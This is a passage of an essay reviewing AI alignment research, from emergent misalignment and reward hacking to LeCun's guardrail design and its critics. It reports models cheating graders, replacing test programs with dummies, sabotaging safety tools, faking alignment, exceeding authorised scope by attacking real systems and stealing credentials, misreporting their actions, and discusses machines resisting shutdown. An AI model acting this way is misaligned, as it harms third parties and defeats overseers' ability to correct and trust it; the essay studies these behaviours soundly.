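In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They trained several models, including GPT-4o, a little further on 6,000 examples. According to Quanta Magazine, each example paired an ordinary request, such as one for a function that copies a file, with code containing a security flaw. Nothing in the examples marked the code as insecure.

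The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but its answers on subjects unrelated to code also changed. They included a statement that AI should enslave humans and, for a user who complained of having had enough of her husband, a suggestion to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. The model gave clearly misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 percent on a larger set, whereas the original GPT-4o almost never did. When asked to rate its own alignment out of 100, it answered 40.

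Two results suggest that the extra training had not simply undone the model's safety training. The model still refused to give a recipe for napalm, and models trained to stop refusing harmful requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than it did.

A control experiment suggests a better explanation. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original team also trained models on the same flawed code, but with the user asking for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. A programmer who hides flaws in a customer's code is probably malicious, unlike one who writes them for a lesson. The model seems to have learned what sort of character would write such answers, and then behaved like that character elsewhere.

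Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence of such characters inside the model. They reproduced the effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. They then used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal activity into 2.1 million components, which people can often interpret. From the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training, they picked the ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The most effective one corresponded to a toxic persona. Turning it up made an ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better.

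In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of similar components in four other models. They searched a million web documents for text related to these components and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This bears on Zador and LeCun's argument that machines will have no urge to dominate because they did not evolve. A model can apparently pick up a villain's manner from text about villains, even though its builders did not choose that manner. It is unclear whether the model also gains anything like an urge.

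Skeptics have several good replies. Few developers would knowingly train a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the misaligned models mostly wrote about harm rather than causing any. When Wang and colleagues used natural, human-written data, they found broad misalignment only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. They also found that about 200 good examples, even on unrelated subjects, fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. If 200 examples can undo the damage from 6,000, builders seem to have plenty of control.

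Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such repairs remove misalignment completely. In one experiment they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. It also behaved normally when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

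The same pattern appeared with insecure code. The table compares ordinary questions with the same questions plus an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

| Training given to GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers in code format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversation | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good conversation | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
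| Insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | Near zero | 0.41% |

The bottom row supports the skeptics, because a thorough repair left very little misalignment even in the worst format. The upper rows are more worrying, because a tester who asked only ordinary questions would have approved a model that gave malicious answers more than a fifth of the time in another format. To control what a model has learned, builders need to know which questions to test it with, and few people would think to include questions about fishing.

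### Models that learned to cheat

Betley's team chose the bad examples themselves, but in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study Anthropic published in November 2025, a model produced its own. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the result, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Reward hacking means getting the score without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to write a working program can write one that quits before the tests run, so the grader records no failures.

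The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes one of the experiments, in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it in real programming environments. In another version, they taught it the cheats by training it on invented documents that described them. The model learned to cheat and, without being trained or told to, also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be aligned. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* adds that the model sabotaged safety tools, also without being trained or told to, and that Anthropic had used the same environments in developing Claude.

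One fix that worked, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other kinds of bad behaviour. Strict instructions not to cheat had the opposite effect. This makes sense if the model is learning what kind of character it is. A boxer who hits people in the ring is following the rules and may be gentle at home, while someone who hits people against the rules is probably dangerous elsewhere too.

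Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment on Meta's openly available Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would usually fail. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. Jose and Stastny then measured misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1. In one evaluation, the model played a trading assistant that could expand its influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. The models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five training runs. With an inoculation prompt, the scores were about the same as for models that had never learned to cheat.

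Jose and Stastny also tried to protect the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as useful and compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards the model's answers agreed with this view, even under hostile questioning. But once it had learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, which was worse than with no preparation. The builders had changed the model's stated views but still could not predict how further training would change it. This is strong evidence against the premise about control, though it comes from a single model.

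Other attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tested four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. All four learned to cheat when given hints, but the misalignment was inconsistent. One of the worst models framed the colleague in 65 percent of trials but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5 percent of Betley's questions.

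Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found even less misalignment. They gave two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, a wide variety of programming tasks and let them discover the cheats for themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models scored about zero on Anthropic's misalignment tests, except that Kimi sometimes failed one that it had also failed before training. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke misalignment by telling the model during training that cheating was terrible and evil, but none appeared.

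Both models became misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them directly on examples of bad behaviour, so neither was immune. The researchers suspect that the models had learned a set of tricks rather than a new character, but they allow that their training may have been too short or too weak. Cheating doesn't always lead to malice, but no builder of a commercial product wants a model that cheats, and the models in all of these studies learned to do so easily.

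### An Anthropic model that would do anything for a high score

The strongest follow-up also came from Anthropic. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own training environments, all of which they knew could be cheated. They consider the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, a plausible stand-in for what an ordinary training run would produce if the company had not worked hard to prevent and detect reward hacking.

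They then put the model in simulations of recent security incidents. In one, they told it that it had real internet access but was not permitted to attack anything outside the exercise. It attacked an outside company's systems even after describing them as real. In another, based on the break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it stole credentials and tried to take over the program that would grade it. In a third, it read notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset but had stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus then attacked Hugging Face to get the answer key. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader.

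Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack, so the training very likely changed it. Qi and colleagues conclude only tentatively that reward hacking is a plausible risk factor behind the real incidents, since other companies' models may have gone wrong for other reasons.

Hacker-Opus is more like Russell's coffee robot than the villain that recommended antifreeze. Its written reasoning was strongly aimed at pleasing the grader or getting a high score, and when there was no clear grader it appeared to be aligned. The researchers found no sign that it had a goal of preserving itself or gaining rewards beyond the task. It did harm because harm was useful for the task, which is how instrumental convergence is supposed to work. Eighty flawed environments had rewarded behaviour that fitted the objective "satisfy the grader at any cost", though no one at Anthropic had written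 that objective.

A skeptic can object that the researchers deliberately chose bad environments, so the experiment shows only that careless training produces a bad model. That is true, and it is why the researchers call their model a proxy. But the objection is less reassuring if careful developers can't easily avoid the problem. Qi and colleagues say that reward hacking is very hard to get rid of in large training runs and will probably get harder as models become smarter, because smarter models find more ways to cheat.

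LeCun could accept all these results and keep his conclusion, since he thinks language models are unsafe and wants engineers to build a different kind of machine. But then the claim that no one would build a dangerous machine can only apply to those future machines, because companies are already building language models.

### Building, testing and releasing

A company that builds a model trains it, tests it, and then decides whether to release it. In September 2026 OpenAI reached the testing stage with a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) says the company had planned to launch it in October, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, and that it could carry out more complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI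 Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other tested whether it reported the actions it had taken.

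OpenAI's experience counts against the claim that no one would build a dangerous machine. The company has money, expertise and strong commercial reasons to want a model that stays within its instructions and accurately reports what it did. It still produced one that was worse than its predecessor in both respects. The faults were nowhere near a threat to humanity, so the case does not show that anyone will build a machine that is. But it does show that wanting a well-behaved model and knowing how to train one do not guarantee getting one.

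The same case supports the claim that no one would *release* a dangerous machine. OpenAI found the fault, gave up a planned launch and said so publicly. LeCun and Pinker would have predicted roughly this, and it is better evidence for their view than any comparison with cars.

Deciding not to release a dangerous model doesn't prevent harm that the model does during testing. Car manufacturers test brakes on a closed track that a failing car can't leave, but AI tests are not always contained in this way. In 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security tests. Its evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet.

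In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed, and fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic replayed the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It never pursued anything beyond its assigned exercise, and Anthropic believes that properly isolated tests would have prevented all four incidents. That is a reasonable defence of testing, but it depends on people isolating every test correctly.

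The decision to release a model also depends on whether tests find its faults. Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not reveal misalignment this severe in its models. It had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Similarly, Qi and colleagues say that ordinary alignment tests would hardly have revealed that anything was wrong with Hacker-Opus. So skeptics can claim at most that no one would *knowingly* release a dangerous machine.

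Repeated testing can weaken even that protection. Suppose a test misses a certain fault one time in ten. If a company trains ten versions that all have the fault, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 65 percent. The company would then release it in good faith. To avoid this, developers have to find out why a version failed and remove the cause, instead of retraining until one passes.

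Results from Anthropic's later models suggest that developers can make real progress. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so about 30 percent of the time. The two newer models also did best on a test of biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence to justify what the model is already doing. Anthropic found that more alignment exercises in training reduced this habit, which may explain some of the improvement, but it could not find a single root cause.

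LeCun described this kind of correction in his account of Facebook's feed. But Anthropic is cautious about how far simulation results apply to the real world. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have been more careful with real systems, though Mythos 5 had also stated that real systems were simulated.

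## Guardrails built into the machine: LeCun's design and its critics

LeCun thinks today's language models are unsafe and that more training won't fix them. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) pointed out that these models write one token (a word or part of one) at a time. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. If e is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer has about a 37 percent chance of being correct. This estimate was too pessimistic, because it assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, and current models often catch their own mistakes. But LeCun concluded that language models needed a major redesign, and he already had a design to propose.

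### How the machine would choose an action

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, described the design that he later called objective-driven AI. Its main parts are:

- Perception, which estimates the present state of the world from sensors.
- The world model, which predicts the state that will follow a given action.
- The actor, which proposes sequences of actions.
- The intrinsic cost, a fixed formula that scores how bad a state is, much as pain and hunger do for an animal.
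- The critic, a trainable network that predicts how much intrinsic cost a state will lead to later.
- The configurator, which adjusts the other parts to suit the task.

The critic learns from a short-term memory that stores past states and their costs. If a robot has often dropped cups a few seconds after its tray began to wobble, the critic learns to assign a high cost as soon as the tray wobbles.

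Suppose the robot has to take a kitchen knife from the table to the sink. The perception module locates the knife, the sink and any people. The actor proposes a route, the world model predicts what will happen at each step, and the cost module scores the predictions. The actor keeps changing the route to lower the score until it can't find a better one. The robot takes the first step, looks again and replans. Engineers have used this method, called model predictive control, since the 1950s. In LeCun's version, the machine learns its world model and part of its cost, so engineers don't have to write them all out as equations.

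In the 2023 slides he divides the cost into a task objective, which measures how far the machine is from its goal, and guardrail objectives, which apply at every step of the plan and never change. If the guardrails are strict limits, the planning step is:

In LeCun's design, the system chooses actions a[0], …, a[T−1] to minimise the objective Task(s[1], …, s[T]), subject to G<sub>i</sub>(s[t]) ≤ 0 for every guardrail i and every step t. It predicts each state from the previous state and action, using s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).

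Here s[t] is the state of the world at step t, Pred is the world model, and G<sub>i</sub> is a number that rises above zero when a state breaks guardrail i. For the knife, G could be one metre minus the distance between the blade and the nearest person.

This design is attractive partly because the machine can reject a dangerous action without having tried it. LeCun's example is a self-driving car, which may need thousands of trials to learn by reinforcement that taking a bend too fast makes it skid, whereas a person can predict the skid. The machine also produces its plan and predicted consequences before it acts, so a person could in principle inspect them.

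### What "by construction" would guarantee

In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun says engineers could hard-wire the objectives so that the system "by construction, cannot produce an output that does not abide by the guardrails". He also says nobody has begun to solve the engineering problem, because nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system yet.

The promise holds only if the guardrails are strict limits, and the 2022 paper adds everything up instead. The total cost of a state is the intrinsic cost plus the critic's estimate, and each of these is a weighted sum of several terms. In a sum, breaking a guardrail has a price, and the machine will pay it if it saves enough elsewhere. Suppose each second costs the robot one point, and bringing the blade within a metre of a child costs five:

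| Plan | Time | Cost with a 5-point penalty | Allowed under a strict limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight past the child | 10 seconds | 15 | No |
| Go round the table | 18 seconds | 18 | Yes |
| Wait for the child to leave | 60 seconds | 60 | Yes |

The robot goes round the table under a strict limit. With a penalty of five points, it carries the knife past the child instead, because doing so saves eight points. A penalty above eight would prevent this, but if a chair blocked the way round the table, the robot would wait only if the penalty were above 50.

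Strict limits, however, can leave the planner with no permitted action. If the child runs up to the robot, every plan, including standing still, breaks the one-metre rule. The designers then need a further rule for choosing the least bad action, which again means assigning penalties to violations.

LeCun also wants the configurator to adjust the weights in the sum so that the machine can concentrate on different subgoals at different times. If the configurator cut the weight on the knife penalty to a tenth, the penalty for passing the child would be only half a point. LeCun warned that elaborate adjustment of the intrinsic cost could make the machine's basic drives, including the terms for safety, hard to control, so he suggested allowing only simple changes to its weights. He left open how the configurator would learn to break a complex task into subgoals.

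The design also has a faster way of acting that bypasses the guardrails. Planning is slow, and because the machine has only one world model, it can plan only one complex task at a time. So LeCun has it train a second network to imitate its finished plans, after which it can act from habit, like an experienced driver changing gear. He writes that this reactive process uses neither the world model nor the cost to choose the action. The network imitates plans that passed the check, but only approximately, and circumstances may have changed since then, for example if a child has come into the kitchen. Engineers could make the machine check its habitual actions too, but it would lose much of the speed gained by acting from habit.

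### The guardrails LeCun has named

In August 2025, LeCun named two guardrails he considered essential, submission to humans and empathy. He was replying to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him and Bengio. Hinton had told a conference in Las Vegas that submission wouldn't work because people could not keep superintelligent machines permanently subservient, and that they should instead give the machines something like a mother's instinct to care for her baby. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes LeCun calling Hinton's proposal "a simplified version" of what he had been proposing for years.

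LeCun also wanted many simple, low-level rules. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives two of his examples: don't run people over, and don't swing your arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. He compared all of these guardrails to the instincts that evolution hard-wired into animals.

Engineers can test low-level rules, because a robot either swings its arm near people or it doesn't. But a clear rule can still miss an important case. The rule about swinging doesn't stop the robot from putting the knife down on a low table where the child can reach it. A rule against harming the child might not stop it either, if the robot plans only 30 seconds ahead and the child picks up the knife after a minute. In LeCun's design, the critic covers this gap by estimating later costs, but it is a trained network, so its estimates are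 not hard-wired.

The broad guardrails could cover cases that nobody put on the list, but they are far harder to write. If a woman orders the robot to lock her husband out of the house, submission conflicts with empathy. If the husband then orders it to open the door, the robot cannot obey them both.

### When the prediction is wrong

The planner checks the guardrails against predicted states, so even a perfect guardrail can only prevent actions that the machine predicts will break a rule. A robot that has never moved on a wet floor may predict that it will stop a metre short of a child, and then slide into her. LeCun's 2023 slides list planning with inaccurate world models as an unsolved problem, in particular how to prevent bad plans where the model is uncertain.

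LeCun suggests having the world model predict several possible outcomes, so that the planner can consider the average or the worst. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives the example of a driver who slows down at a junction in case another car fails to stop. A guardrail that had to hold only in the most likely outcome would let the driver carry straight on, since the other car usually stops, but requiring it to hold in every possible outcome would rule out driving at all. Engineers therefore have to pick an acceptable risk, such as one crash in a million crossings, and the guarantee then depends on how accurately the machine estimates that risk.

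In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss machines that could judge how reliable their predictions are. This would help a planner avoid actions whose results it can't reliably predict. But LeCun wants machines to use this ability to learn. When a system is unsure what an action will do, he says, it should take the action, observe the result and correct its model, as babies do when they throw toys from a high chair to see whether they fall. This is a good way to learn about gravity, but experimenting with a kitchen knife could injure someone. The designers would have to decide where the machine may experiment, which would require knowing in advance which experiments are harmless.

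### The plan that slips through

Even with a sensible guardrail and an accurate world model, a planner's search could turn up a harmful plan that the guardrail wrongly passes. Nobody can write empathy as a simple formula, so engineers would probably train a network to recognise harm, and trained networks make mistakes. Suppose this one wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000. It would almost certainly reject any single harmful plan, but a planner may consider thousands. If the planner considers 10,000 harmful plans and the errors are independent, the chance that the guardrail rejects them all is 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 percent. LeCun applies the same formula to language models, counting tokens instead of harmful plans.

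| Harmful plans considered | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.99% |

A guardrail that is good enough for a weak planner may be inadequate for a strong one, which can find more harmful plans. To keep the chance of any harmful plan getting through to 1 percent, a guardrail facing 10,000 of them could wrongly approve only about one in a million. With 100,000 harmful plans, the limit would be about one in ten million.

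The planner picks the plan with the lowest task cost, so it won't necessarily carry out a harmful plan that passes. Suppose it also considers 10,000 safe plans. If harmful plans are no better for the task than safe ones, the chance that it chooses a harmful plan is only about one in 10,000. If they are always better, the chance is the full 63 percent. The risk therefore depends heavily on how often causing harm helps with the task. Harm rarely helps a robot wash dishes, but it might quite often help a machine run a company in a competitive market, where lying to customers or sabotaging a rival can be profitable.

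Assuming that the guardrail's errors are independent can also make the risk look higher or lower than it is. If the 10,000 harmful plans are really 100 plans with trivial variations, and the guardrail treats all the variations of a plan alike, the chance that any get through falls to about 1 percent. But LeCun wants every part of the machine to be differentiable, meaning that the planner can calculate which small changes to a plan would lower its cost. Since a harmful plan that the guardrail mistakes for a safe one has a low cost, the planner moves towards such mistakes rather than encountering them at random.

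LeCun could reply that a good planner won't consider thousands of harmful plans. He tells Manyika that most interesting search problems are too big to solve by brute force, and that programs for chess and Go use a network to pick out the few moves worth exploring. A robot with a well-trained actor might come up with only 100 harmful plans per task, which gives a 1 percent chance of a mistake on each task. But if it does 100 tasks a day, it comes up with 10,000 harmful plans, and the chance of at least one mistake that day is back to 63 percent.

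### Byrnes's critique

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the most detailed criticism of the design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He argues that some of the cost functions LeCun suggests would make the machine dangerous, and that nobody knows how to write the ones that would make it kind.

LeCun's paper mentions hunger, pain and curiosity as possible parts of the intrinsic cost. For a robot, hunger might mean a low battery. If the robot expects that people may not recharge it, it has a reason to persuade them to or, better still, to make sure it never has to ask. Pain gives it a reason to gain control over anyone who might damage it, and curiosity gives it a reason to get free of people who don't offer it enough that is new. This is instrumental convergence again, except that the designers would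 be adding the motives on purpose.

Byrnes doubts that leaving out those three costs would solve the problem. He thinks the machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and that useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentives. Another answer is that people also feel hunger, pain and curiosity, and many of them are still good colleagues. Byrnes replies that most people are also innately kind. A sociopath gets hungry too, but won't become kind just because others treat him well.

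So the machine needs cost terms that produce kindness, but LeCun's paper describes them in only a few phrases, such as finding people's pain unpleasant and their praise rewarding. Byrnes had to guess how LeCun would turn this into code, and admits he may be wrong. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame out of ten on five things: interacting with people, people nearby feeling joy, having company, receiving praise, and people nearby being in pain. Engineers train a network to predict a weighted total of these ratings, with pain counted as a negative, then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

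If all five have equal weight, a pleasant family dinner might score 8 for interaction, 6 for joy, 9 for company and 2 for praise, minus 1 for pain, a total of 24. Byrnes then imagines the robot strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin drips, so that they thank it deliriously all day. That could score 10 on each of the first four and 0 for pain, a total of 40.

LeCun could and should add a low-level rule against strapping people down or drugging them, but Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on the heroin example. The frozen network has learned from ordinary scenes, while a powerful planner can bring about scenes that nobody has labelled, and it will favour those the network overrates. In a milder example, films of happy people also raise the robot's score, so it starts making its own and learns that certain odd textures raise the score further. The critic has the same weakness, because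 it has to estimate the cost of plans unlike any it has learned from.

Byrnes also considered penalizing any plan too far from what the machine has seen before. He thinks the idea may have merit, but the simplest versions would stop the machine from inventing anything. LeCun's wish to keep plans out of uncertain territory would face the same problem, since a machine that designs new medicines must enter such territory to be useful.

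Byrnes and LeCun agree that the problem is unsolved but disagree about whether it can wait. LeCun calls it a complicated engineering problem that has to wait for a good design. Byrnes compares the paper to a proposal for breeding a new intelligent species that gives only a few vague sentences to whether the species will care about people. He thinks researchers should stop and settle that question first, because otherwise they might learn to build a capable machine years before they learn to build a kind one. He grants that a kind machine is probably possible, since people have brains and are sometimes nice, but adds that their niceness may depend on growing up in a human body among other people.

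I think Byrnes is right that the paper doesn't explain how to write such a cost, and that criticism holds even if his guesses about the details are wrong. His prediction that the machine would probably seek power is less well supported. It assumes a planner strong enough to find plans for gaining power and low-level rules too weak to block them, and nobody has yet built either.

### Could a modified design work?

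One commenter replied to Byrnes that the intrinsic cost would probably not take raw video as input. LeCun's world model uses a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of a scene and ignores details such as the exact movement of leaves. A guardrail that used the summary would be harder to fool with odd textures. Byrnes agreed that this might help but thought it would make labelling harder, because people can tell whether a video shows someone in pain but can't interpret a summary made of several thousand numbers.

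Another reader suggested training separate networks to translate those numbers into readable text, and adding what he called an altruism controller. The exchange led to a further post arguing that a modified version of LeCun's design might be alignable, and later to a proposal to train the machine on the output of a language model playing an exemplary person. That proposal would make LeCun's design depend on the kind of system he invented it to replace. Neither proposal shows that a modified machine would be safe, but both show that Byrnes's objections apply to a particular sketch, which engineers could change.

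Byrnes himself sees one advantage in machines of this type. Engineers know where the world model and the critic are each stored, even if both are a mess of a trillion numbers, and that gives them more ways to intervene. In a language model, whatever serves as a goal is mixed up with everything else. Another reader warned that the components' labels could mislead, because a critic may also learn to do some planning.

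### Objectives that people can update and costs they can't

In 2019 LeCun told Russell that objectives must be updatable, because nobody can predict all the effects of a fixed one. In 2022 he wrote that the intrinsic cost "must be immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)". These requirements address different dangers. Updating objectives lets people correct the designers' mistakes, while fixing the intrinsic cost keeps the machine from drifting into bad behaviour, for example by learning to assign a low cost to situations that should have a high one.

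The trainable parts of the design reconcile the two only partly. Experience will correct the critic if it underestimates how often a wobbling tray leads to broken cups, and the configurator can replace a foolish subgoal. But if the intrinsic cost counts a drugged smile as joy, more training will only make the critic better at predicting that drugged smiles are good, because the critic is trained to predict the intrinsic cost. Training therefore doesn't fix mistakes about what counts as harm, which are the ones people would most need to correct.

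One of Byrnes's readers proposed treating immutability as a matter of degree. The machine could not alter its intrinsic cost while running, but engineers could revise it slowly and cautiously between versions. This is probably the most sensible reading of LeCun, though "external modifications" would then have to mean tampering but not maintenance. It also requires the running machine to let engineers make those revisions, whereas the coffee robot had a reason to lock them out.

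The submission guardrail LeCun proposed in 2025 could solve this if submission includes letting people change the guardrails. But that guardrail would have to be right the first time, because an error in it might prevent people from correcting the others.

Another problem, which Byrnes raised in the comments, is that a fixed guardrail has to read a world model that keeps learning. Suppose the 17th number in the model's summary of a scene stands for the distance to the nearest person, and the guardrail requires it to be at least one metre. After more training, the 17th number might stand for the brightness of the room. The guardrail's code would be the same, but it would now check the brightness instead of the robot's distance from people. The reader who proposed gradual immutability suggested slowing the learning down so that the high-level concepts hardly change over five years. That might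 keep the guardrail accurate, but it would limit the learning that makes the design attractive.

### Bengio's machine without goals

In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, Bengio said that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, because goals could give them dangerous drives. LeCun disagreed with the whole premise and said he didn't think any system could do anything useful without an objective. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces part of his response. He agreed with Bengio that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but he thinks this is because they lack objectives.

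Some of this disagreement is about what "objective" means. Language models have objectives in the sense of a quantity that training raises or lowers. LeCun means that the finished model doesn't use an objective when it answers. It mimics behaviour from its training data, as his 2023 slides put it, and has no place to attach a guardrail. Bengio worries that training gives such a model goals anyway. Anthropic's Hacker-Opus suggests that they may both be right. No one gave it an explicit objective to plan by, but it still picked up a bad one and would do almost anything for a high score.

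Bengio calls his own design Scientist AI. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system trained to give truthful answers through transparent, probabilistic reasoning, with the aim of understanding the world rather than pleasing or persuading anyone. Accuracy is still an objective in the broad sense, but Bengio wants the system to have no preference about how the world turns out. Similarly, a weather forecaster paid for accuracy has no reason to care whether it rains, provided the forecaster can't affect the weather.

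Bengio and LeCun clash more directly over subgoals. In *AI Scientists*, Bengio warns that an agent with a goal such as curing cancer will create its own subgoals, that people may not be able to foresee them, and that avoiding being turned off is likely to be among them. LeCun's machine creates subgoals by design. In his slides, getting from New York University to Paris requires getting to the airport, which requires finding a taxi, which requires walking down to the street. He would apply guardrails at every level. This would work for subgoals that break a written rule, but Bengio is worried about subgoals that nobody foresaw.

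LeCun's objection that a system without goals isn't useful has some force, because people want machines that do things. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, has an answer. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio launched it in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, and that an honest AI of this kind could serve as a guardrail for other systems. It could, for example, estimate the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm, and block the action if the chance is too high. The two designs are therefore closer than the argument in February suggests, since both would predict the consequences of actions and stop the bad ones. LeCun builds the guardrail into the machine that has the goal of completing the task, while Bengio puts it in a separate system without that goal.

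Separating the guardrail from the agent doesn't remove the search problem. If the honest AI wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that can keep submitting plans will eventually get one through. But a separate guardrail could count its refusals and alert a human after twenty. LeCun's planner discards bad plans as a normal part of planning, so a long run of rejected plans wouldn't indicate a problem.

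### Russell's uncertain machine

Russell would keep the goal but leave the machine unsure what that goal is, as in the example of the coffee and the bleach. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he proposed machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, which they learn about from what people do.

The uncertainty that makes such a machine accept being switched off also gives it a reason to ask before acting. Suppose it calculates that a plan has a 90 percent chance of being worth 10 points to people and a 10 percent chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 9 − 2 = 7 points on average. If the machine asks first, people will veto the plan if it is bad, so asking is worth 9 points, minus perhaps half a point for the delay, and the machine asks. LeCun's planner would go ahead with the same plan if it passed the guardrails, because the planner has no uncertainty about whether they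 are the right ones.

The machine becomes less likely to ask as it grows more confident. If it becomes 99 percent sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7 points and asking is worth 9.9 − 0.5 = 9.4, so it stops asking. People would want this if the confidence is justified, but an overconfident machine will go ahead without asking in exactly the cases where they would have stopped it. Russell's designers would also have to correctly specify how behaviour reveals preferences, much as LeCun's would have to get the intrinsic cost right. This is hard because a smoker who buys cigarettes, for example, may sincerely want to quit. Russell's machine does have the advantage of treating a strange new plan as a reason to check with someone.

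### A design that still needs testing

In October 2026, LeCun told Fortune that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said the sandboxes, or sealed-off environments, in which they ran were "leaky and horribly designed", and called such incidents totally preventable.

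If LeCun is right, the incident is a decent argument for his design, because guardrails are meant to stop an agent from doing what people ask without regard to the consequences. But a sandbox is a safety barrier too. Well-paid engineers at a leading company had every reason to make this one hold, and by his account they designed it horribly. Engineers would also have to write the guardrails in an objective-driven machine, and they could get those wrong too.

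LeCun is now executive chairman of AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs, which he co-founded to build systems of this kind. On its website, the company promises systems that plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails", for uses such as robotics, healthcare and industrial control. The site gives no test results for those guardrails. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, the company's vice-president for world models, said that it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). LeCun's 2023 slides included results for recognising images and tracking motion, which are relevant to the world model but not to safety.

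This makes it hard to compare his design with language models. Researchers have sent language models tens of thousands of shutdown requests and counted the refusals, so the models' faults are at least partly known. To test an objective-driven machine fairly, researchers would give it tasks where the quickest plan breaks a guardrail and count how often it actually breaks one, since its own predictions would never show a violation. They would then let the planner search ten times and a hundred times as many plans to see whether the count goes up.

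## Jet engines and laws: can safety come from trial and correction?

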